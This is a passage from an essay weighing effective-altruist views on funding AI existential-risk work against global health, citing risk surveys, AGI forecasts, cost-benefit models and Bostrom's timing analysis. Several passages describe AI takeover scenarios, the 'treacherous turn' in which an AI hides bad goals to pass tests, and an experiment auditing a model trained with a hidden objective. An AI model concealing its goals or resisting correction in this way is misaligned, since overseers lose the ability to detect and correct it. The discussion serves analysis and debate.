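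Greaves and MacAskill add that a donor who does not know what to do can pay for research or invest the money until better opportunities appear. Investments earned about 7 percent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, and some charitable funds have lasted for centuries. Waiting makes sense for a risk such as asteroids, which changes little from one century to the next. It would work poorly for AI if superintelligence arrived within a few decades, because the catastrophe might come before the donor had spent the money.

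## The view that the danger to people now alive is reason enough

The case for reducing the risk from AI can leave out future generations. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 800 million, about as many as die from all other causes in 13 years. Someone who gives no weight to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ later lives still has reason to reduce that risk. Thorstad's objection that later dangers would probably cut the future short does not apply here, because the calculation includes only people who are already alive.

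The argument's premises are that the probability of catastrophe is substantial, that AI capable of causing one will arrive soon enough to affect people now living, and that nobody could undo the loss. A person can accept all three without being a longtermist.

### How likely the experts think it is

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known single estimate, a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. This was Ord's personal judgment, and he warned that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

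Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and reported it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought."

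The Forecasting Research Institute tried another method in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists argued for months with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. Since nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having forecast it, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. The two groups' forecasts were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

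| Who | Outcome | Period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% (one person's view) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

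The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Ord's category includes futures in which people survive under permanent misrule, while the tournament counted only the near-total death of the species. Wording also affects the answers more than it should. In 2023, some respondents gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their colleagues gave 5 percent for a broader outcome that includes this one and so must be at least as probable.

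The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard University that used nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced in the two years between the polls. Researchers select themselves too, since people who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid the field, and those who reply to a survey about AI risk may care about it more than those who don't.

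Prominent individuals disagree even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave 10 to 20 percent. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer the chance was at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high," according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post).

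No one has a record of correct predictions about human extinction, so we can't tell which group is best calibrated. The figures do show that the concern extends well beyond effective altruists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, though a researcher could want that while thinking extinction very unlikely.

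### How near advanced AI may be

Forecasts of arrival usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. By late 2026, some people building such systems expected one within a few years. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years. He sets a demanding standard, an "Einstein test" that would require a system that knows only the physics of 1911 to derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI," which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg gave minimal AGI a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

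Researchers outside the companies have tended to give later dates, and their answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task. In the same survey, the median estimate for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events are nearly identical.

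Recent experience suggests that the later dates deserve less trust. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, while company heads were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent in September. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize class. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

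Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 and the score was 72.6. Forecasters missed by more on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. They had also expected little effect on employment and national income so far, and Todd agrees that they were right.

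These errors lower confidence in the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the extent that it depended on slow progress, but they don't show what the figure should be. If someone believed that even very capable AI would be easy to control, a rapid rise in a test score would give them no reason to change their mind.

Others think the danger itself has come closer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

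### Why start before the danger is plain

If Bostrom is right that a hostile superintelligence would prevent anyone from correcting it, developers get no second attempt and must do the work that normally follows an accident before one happens. Waiting for proof is dangerous even if the probability of disaster is modest, because only the disaster itself would be conclusive proof.

The work also takes time. Chemists published the first warning that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through that process, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely covered. Training a new researcher takes about five years, so if Hassabis's forecast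 is right, a student who starts a doctorate on AI safety now will finish after AGI has arrived.

A 2025 count by Stephen McAleese found only about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. Effective altruists usually hold that an extra person or dollar does more good in a neglected field, provided there is something useful to do.

The argument for starting early is most vulnerable on that last condition. In 2012 Karnofsky expected that any theory of safe AI written at the time would be useless by the time anyone needed it, and researchers today may also be studying the wrong kind of system. A near date makes the problem more urgent, but it also rules out the slowest remedies. A treaty that takes 13 years to negotiate would come too late for a system that arrives in three. People who hold this view and expect AGI very soon should therefore favor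 measures that companies and governments can adopt quickly, such as outside testing, over long programs of basic research.

### What governments' own standards would justify

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies use a value of about $10 million per statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

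The same method applies to AI. The United States has about 330 million people, so a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that everyone dies saves 330,000 expected lives. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per American. This figure leaves out future generations and the other 96 percent of the world's population.

A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a hundredth of the risk on Ord's estimate but about a quarter of it on the superforecasters', which is much harder. But $3.3 trillion is the most that such a cut would be worth, and a useful program could cost far less. A $1 billion program pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one in 3.3 million.

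The arithmetic doesn't show whether any government program would achieve that. Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimate that $1 billion would cut the risk by at least one in 100,000, which would mean saving 3,300 expected American lives, worth $33 billion. This estimate supports government spending more strongly than it supports donations. Worldwide, the same cut would save 80,000 people now alive at $12,500 each, about three times what it costs to save a life with mosquito nets.

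The philosopher Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, who had pressed Karnofsky on existential risk in 2007, think governments should use this kind of reasoning instead of longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that a government that accepted the longtermist argument could justify almost any sacrifice by its present citizens, which voters in a democracy would not accept. Standard cost-benefit analysis counts only what those citizens would pay for their own safety, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that this is enough to support much more spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

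The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a 1 percent risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person a year, or about 5 percent of national income. Jones then built a fuller model that accounts for how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 percent of national income was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. In the United States, 1 percent would be roughly $300 billion a year, about 6,000 times what effective altruism's largest funder spent on AI safety in 2024.

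Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of national income to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that a country can bear such costs. It is weaker evidence that Americans would choose to bear them to reduce the risk from AI, because Covid was already killing people and everyone could see what the restrictions were for.

The method becomes unreliable when the risks are large. Economists infer the $10 million figure from choices about small dangers, such as the extra pay that workers accept for hazardous jobs. At that rate, each person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk of death, but most people don't have that much. This limits what a society could spend, but it hardly suggests that a danger ten times greater deserves no more attention.

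### How the same premises can favor speed

The calculations so far include only the money a government spends on safety. If safety requires delaying AI, people now alive may also lose what AI could have done for them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of the delay.

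Jones studied this trade-off in an earlier model, in which a society chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption, so they should accept little risk for growth alone, but far more if AI also lengthens their lives. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model and finds that the case for accepting high risk weakens if the economy can grow without AI.

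Bostrom (2026) takes the argument furthest. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, but will eventually die without it. Bostrom had already acknowledged in *Superintelligence* that considering only existing people favors speed, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*.

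His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

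which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people would act on life expectancy alone. Bostrom observes that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The 97 percent figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, but the practical choice is usually when to build it.

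For that choice, Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance each year of dying from other causes. If the risk of disaster is 20 percent and a year of research removes a tenth of it, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent. The year's deaths from other causes cancel that relative gain of 2.5 percent. At that rate of research, if the risk is below about 20 percent, waiting lowers a person's overall chance of surviving. The delays in the table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his assumptions.

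| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When progress is slow, it makes sense to launch early even at very high risk, because waiting gains little. In earlier work from 2003, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, because he counted everyone who might ever live. If only people now alive count, the same cut justifies a delay of about five months.

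Some of this impatience comes from a simplification. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5 percent chance of death every year, although most people die in old age. His figure is about three times the world's actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year. Using 0.8 percent in the same formula lengthens the best delay in the 20 percent example from eight months to about eleven years. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay under his other assumptions is somewhere between those two figures.

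The best delay also depends on what people value. With a starting risk of 50 percent and research that removes 1 percent of it each year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best even for everyone now alive.

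In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. In one scenario, where AGI would normally arrive in five years with a 20 percent risk of disaster, the best course in the model is to reach it immediately and then wait 1.3 years. This is almost the opposite of the argument for starting early, and it depends on developers being able to stop once they have AGI, while their competitors are close behind. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and that he has left out considerations needed for an overall judgment.

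In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's paper exposes a problem with the third premise. Extinction is permanent, but so is each death from old age. If we count only the losses of individual people, we have to weigh both in the same way, and irreversibility no longer automatically favors caution. It does so only if the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it also prevents later generations or ends the shared human project, or if it is wrong to impose such a gamble on people who haven't agreed to it.

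### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also appeal to the lives of people now alive, but conclude that development must stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a modern AI's goals come from training and aren't written by engineers, who therefore cannot know or choose what those goals will be. They expect almost any superintelligence made this way to kill everyone, and think developers would get only one try. They call for a worldwide ban on building more advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of powerful chips.

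Bostrom describes their proposed treaty as unlimited in duration, though he thinks they would accept superintelligence after a very long delay. They have suggested using genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to manage the transition safely.

Much of this disagreement concerns probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk above 95 percent. If the risk is 99 percent and there is no prospect of making AI safer, under Bostrom's model it is also best never to launch. But starting from the same 99 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only 16 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 58 years if it removes a thousandth. To defend a much longer ban solely for the sake of people now alive, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the risk is extreme and that decades of work would barely reduce it. Otherwise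 they have to reject the assumption that a successful launch would give people many centuries of life, or count others besides people now alive.

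## The view that causes with better evidence should come first

Any calculation that favors work on AI risk needs an estimate of how much a given sum of money would reduce the danger, and nobody can measure that. Some effective altruists think this is reason enough to put other causes first. They agree that donors should compare causes by results, and many of them think AI may be dangerous. But they want to give where someone can measure the results, notice mistakes and correct them. They mostly fund global health or animal welfare.

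The journalist Dylan Matthews made the best-known statement of this view in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), after attending the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in California that summer. He described a movement that had begun by fighting poverty and increasingly wanted to fund computer science research to prevent an AI catastrophe. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews noted how many members worked in technology, and thought computer scientists had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science.

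### How feedback corrects an estimate

GiveWell's work on vitamin A supplements is a good example of the kind of correction these donors want. The supplements cost about $2 per child per year, and in trials they lowered the risk of death among children aged six months to five years by 19 percent on average. GiveWell estimated that in the places where they would be used today, they would lower it by only 1 to 11 percent. It still rated its latest grant for the supplements at 25 times the benchmark it uses to compare programs, because it can now direct the money to where they probably do the most good.

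GiveWell's figures still depend on judgment, because analysts have to extrapolate from the trials to present conditions. But other researchers can check many of the inputs, such as how many children lack vitamin A and how many die.

Work for farm animals has some of the same advantages. If a company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, inspectors can check whether it did. Peter Singer, who helped start the modern animal movement and inspired effective altruism, told an interviewer that campaigners had won better laws in some parts of the world (Marchese, 2024, in *Peter Singer*). Even with good evidence about cages, a donor still has to judge how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's death, and no trial can settle that moral question.

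### What $1 billion would have to achieve

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists the average cost of saving a life through each of four programs, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those costs, assuming that each program could spend $1 billion as effectively as it spent the earlier grants and that the world population is 8.3 billion.

| Program | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people now alive |
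|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 0.0034 percentage points |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 250,000 | 0.0030 |
| Cash for parents who have infants vaccinated | $4,500 | 222,000 | 0.0027 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 | 182,000 | 0.0022 |

$1 billion can save 200,000 people if saving a life costs about $5,000. To match that, the same sum spent on AI would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,500.

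Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the money would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, which is less than half of the cut needed to save as many people as the health programs. But they assume only a 0.1 percent risk, of which the money would prevent 1 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, and the money still prevents 1 percent of it, AI work saves about 20 times as many people as the health programs. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, it saves about 1.6 times as many.

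Other corrections are smaller. GiveWell's programs mostly save children under five, who might live another 60 years, while the average person has perhaps 40 years left. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the required cut to about 0.0036 points. GiveWell's record lowers the required cut. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its earlier commitments, totaling more than $1 billion, had saved over 100,000 lives by GiveWell's estimates. That is about half as many as the $5,000 figure implies, perhaps because some of the money was still unspent or went to programs that improve lives without saving them. At that rate, a cut of 0.0012 points would be enough.

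### What could show that the money worked

Suppose a program lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9976 percent. No experiment could detect a change this small. By the usual standards of a medical trial, researchers would need about 2.5 billion worlds with the program and as many without it. Donors have only one world, and they would learn almost nothing from its survival because they could not tell whether they had prevented a disaster or whether there had never been any danger.

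Researchers can test smaller claims. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. This is evidence that inspection can reveal a bad goal in a present-day system.

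Four more conditions must hold for that to lower the risk of extinction. The method must work on present systems, and it must keep working on far more capable ones. Developers must use it, and they must be developers who would not have invented it anyway, although any company has commercial reasons to want a product that follows instructions. If each condition has a 20 percent chance of being met given the ones before it, and the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the work has a one in 6,250 chance of preventing extinction. A $1 billion program of this kind would then save more than six times as many people as the health programs. If each condition has a 10 percent chance, the probability falls to one in 100,000, and the health programs would save more people. Few people could say with confidence which of these figures is closer to the truth.

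The money might also do harm. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in the hope of making AI safer, but OpenAI went on to become a leader in the race to build it. A donor who speeds up a dangerous technology may add to the deaths, which is worse than wasting money on ineffective mosquito nets.

### Whether the numbers are made up

Matthews thought the probabilities used to argue for AI work were made up. Attendees had told him that even a tiny chance of protecting Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives mattered more than fighting poverty. He compared this reasoning to Pascal's mugging in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints.

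Matthews also compared two guesses about how much a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the risk. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ would save 10³⁵ lives on average, while a reduction of about 10⁻⁶⁵ would save a ten-trillionth of a life. He did not believe anyone understood the subject well enough to choose between them.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people who use a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁵ for the effect of a donation have not thought about what it means (Alexander, 2015, in *Stop Adding Zeroes*). He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence when a tornado sweeps him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, just after a tied presidential election and his second lottery win in a row. Alexander multiplied the odds of these events and got about 10⁻⁶⁵. He added that people who worry about AI rarely rely on tiny probabilities.

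This reply works well against Matthews's example, because with 10⁵² lives at stake almost any believable probability favors AI work. It is much weaker when only people now alive count, because estimates such as one in 10,000 and one in a million for each billion dollars are both easy to believe but lead to opposite conclusions.

Alexander pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, so the objection to invented probabilities doesn't apply to every existential risk. Singer has singled out asteroids as a danger that people have a reasonable plan for reducing, which is to find the object early and deflect it. Someone who wants both to protect future generations and to have good evidence could start with asteroids.

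### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving*, written for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) offered a general defense of giving without strong evidence. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Donors who accept only the first kind miss any long shot with a higher expected value.

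Karnofsky argued that a donor who insists on strong evidence of success will usually arrive after others have explored and funded an idea, when extra money does less. In two of his historical examples, donors acted without such evidence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research into farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, commonly credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist and heir, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail.

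He acknowledged that a donor who takes this approach may ignore experts who are right, or listen only to like-minded friends, and he admitted that he lived with people whose advice he relied on. He also noted that famous successes may mislead because people forget the failures. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often such grants succeed, and its author offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it.

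AI risk differs from Karnofsky's examples because donors cannot see whether they succeeded. Farmers could see the larger harvests and women could use the pill, so everyone eventually learned which bets had paid off. A venture capitalist can check the price of a company's shares. Donors who prevent extinction will see an ordinary future, just as they would if they had achieved nothing. Hits-based giving can justify a single bet without proof, but donors who never learn which bets succeeded cannot get better at choosing them.

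### Whether refusing to estimate avoids the problem

Supporters of AI work also argue that nobody can avoid estimating how much that work would reduce the risk, and that leaving the estimate unstated only protects it from criticism. A person who knows they could fund AI work but gives to malaria programs instead, solely to save as many people now alive as possible, acts as though $1 billion spent on AI would cut the risk by less than one in 41,500.

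A donor can make an estimate and still have good reason to prefer better evidence. Suppose that out of 100 proposed projects, 10 would do ten times as much good as mosquito nets and the other 90 would do nothing. If 95 percent of the good projects and 5 percent of the useless ones pass a careful trial, about 9.5 good projects and 4.5 useless ones pass. A project that passes therefore does 6.8 times as much good as nets on average. An expert relying on a hunch might approve 60 percent of the good projects and 50 percent of the useless ones, or 6 good projects and 45 useless ones. A project with only the expert's approval does 1.2 times as much good as nets on average, although its supporters also claim that it would do ten times as much.

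Weak evidence reduces the benefit a donor should expect, but not to zero. If the good projects were a thousand times as effective as bed nets, even a hunch would be worth following. People who count all future generations think AI work is at least that effective, so better evidence for other causes seldom changes their minds.

Matthews eventually decided he had been wrong, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he had not taken the technology "remotely seriously enough." In 2015 he had assumed that mainstream scientists, insurers and banks would already be responding if AI were so important. He now thinks those groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, while people he met at the conference went on to do influential work. Chris Olah, for example, more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris started a safety research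 group.

Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety, but his argument does not depend on his employer. He has good reason to put more trust in these people's predictions about what AI will be able to do. However, the fact that AI became important does not show that their work made it safer, so a donor could trust their predictions and still give to malaria programs.

### Singer's warnings

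Singer's concerns are partly about the movement itself. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019), *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, he supported research on the long-term future but worried that effective altruism might become known mainly for its concern with extinction. He thought far fewer people would respond to that than to poverty or animal suffering. He had seen people join the animal movement because they cared about cats and dogs, then move on to farm animals. In the same way, a broad effective altruism movement could attract people who later become longtermists.

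Two years later, Singer (2021) made a stronger criticism in *The Hinge of History*. He warned that when people view everything in terms of extinction, present problems can seem almost trivial and nearly any measure can seem justified. He noted that Marx never expected a regime to terrorize people in his name, but Lenin and Stalin used his vision of history as an excuse to do so. Singer did not accuse any longtermist of wanting atrocities. He recommended reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future, and thought that relieving poverty and educating people were as likely as almost anything else to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

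Readers of the essay objected that the comparison would also discredit Singer's own cause, since someone could use the suffering of billions of farm animals to excuse violence. They thought a firm rule against violence, whatever the cause, was a better safeguard. They also doubted that fighting poverty would reduce the risk from AI as much as work aimed directly at AI, and Singer gave no evidence that it would. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a 2015 reply to Matthews, makes a more modest version of Singer's point. It argues that work against poverty also has lasting benefits, because healthier people become better educated and more productive.

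Singer told Marchese that it remained an open question how the loss of future lives compares with harm to people who already exist. He thought it could be reasonable to focus on the present because people can be more confident of what they are doing. Marchese asked whether someone should put out a fire now or keep working on a fire retardant that might save millions later. Singer said he would put out the fire, partly because the inventor can go back to work the next day. That reason applies only if the delay is short and the two efforts don't need the same money.

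In his 2024 Bangkok Post column *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, Singer supported a statement calling on rich countries to spend "significant resources" on preventing human extinction. He cited Ord's estimate that the world spends less than 0.001 percent of its income on this, and thought it would be hard to call even 1 percent too much. His position is therefore compatible with far more public spending on AI safety, provided it does not become effective altruism's overriding aim.

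### How the comparison has changed

Neglect was one of the best arguments for AI safety work in the early 2010s. By 2024, Open Philanthropy alone was spending about a hundred times as much on AI safety as the Singularity Institute's entire 2011 budget. If each doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem, an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good after funding grows a hundredfold, so a donor in 2011 could have accepted a much more doubtful estimate of the work's value than a donor today.

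That rule of thumb assumes that the problem has stayed the same. Researchers in 2011 had no advanced systems to study, and they now do, so each dollar may buy more useful knowledge. People also have more reason to expect powerful AI soon. The problem is less neglected than it was, but if the danger is nearer and the work more practical, the value of a dollar may have fallen by far less than a factor of a hundred.

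Aid cuts in 2025 changed the global health side of the comparison. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that about $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to needs created by the cuts, including HIV treatment and malaria prevention. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, sought at least $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. Its chief executive said that every $1.5 billion missing puts 1.1 million lives at risk. If so, saving a life costs less than $1,400, and AI work would have to cut the risk by almost 0.009 percentage points per billion dollars to do as well. But Gavi was raising money and had reason to choose a favorable figure, so GiveWell's estimates are a safer guide.

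Funding has also grown. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which had promised $175 million for the year, raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of that may go to global health.

With more to spend, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard from 8 times its benchmark to 6. A grant that just meets the new minimum does three-quarters as much good per dollar as one that just met the old one. But most grants do much better than the minimum, and GiveWell estimated its 2025 average at about 16 times the benchmark. More than four million young children die every year in poorer countries, so global health is unlikely to run out of good uses for money soon. The aid cuts strengthen the case for health programs and the new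 donations weaken it slightly, but neither changes the result as much as a tenfold disagreement about what AI safety work achieves.

### Preparing for AI as a normal technology

Governments face the same uncertainty, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that governments should not plan around superintelligence at all. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, with people still in control. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy even if the underlying methods improve quickly. They call this the median outcome and do not claim certainty.

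Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of AI risk in policy because nothing supports the numbers. An insurer can set prices using data on millions of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model, so they give personal judgments that may differ by orders of magnitude. If this is right, it also undermines the cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley recommend to governments.

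Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they responded by taking more measurements, which resolved the question. The comparison is a good argument for research. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on AI risks, but they oppose restricting people's freedom on the basis of a danger that reasonable people can doubt.

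Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as through licenses or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The table shows how they think the main policies would work in each future.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible and hard to control |
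|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, early warnings and protection for whistleblowers | Useful | Useful |
| Research on risks and more technical experts in government | Useful | Useful |
| Open-weight models and more competition | Spread power and help defenders | Could release a system nobody can control |
| Licenses and limits on who can build AI | Concentrate power in a few companies | Could help contain it |

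Narayanan and Kapoor would adopt the first two groups of policies however the future turns out. They would pursue openness and competition cautiously and be ready to change course, though nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give control to a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and that its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with a factory. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a clever machine hides its bad goals and so passes early tests like these. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can tackle by inspecting the system and using other AI to detect it. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden objective gives them some support, but the system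 it tested was not clever enough to defeat the inspection.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal." In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be nearly right about jobs in 2035, but argues that a gradual start does not make AI similar to earlier inventions. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan foresaw company heads leaving most big decisions to AI, which would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear that they rejected the idea of AI as a complete exception.

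A favorable review on the legal website Jotwell concludes that anything governments do now to prepare for superintelligence will prove misdirected. In 2012, Karnofsky gave a similar reason for refusing to support the Singularity Institute. The argument is strongest against detailed rules for machines that nobody has built. It does not apply to incident reports or early warnings, which would help governments learn what kind of machine they are dealing with.

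Resilience also requires that people survive the first failure and can still act afterwards. This holds for job losses, fraud and most cyberattacks, but it would not hold if a superintelligence had gained a decisive advantage. A government that relies on resilience alone is therefore betting that no such system will appear before it can change its policy.

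## The view that the concern serves an ideology or an industry

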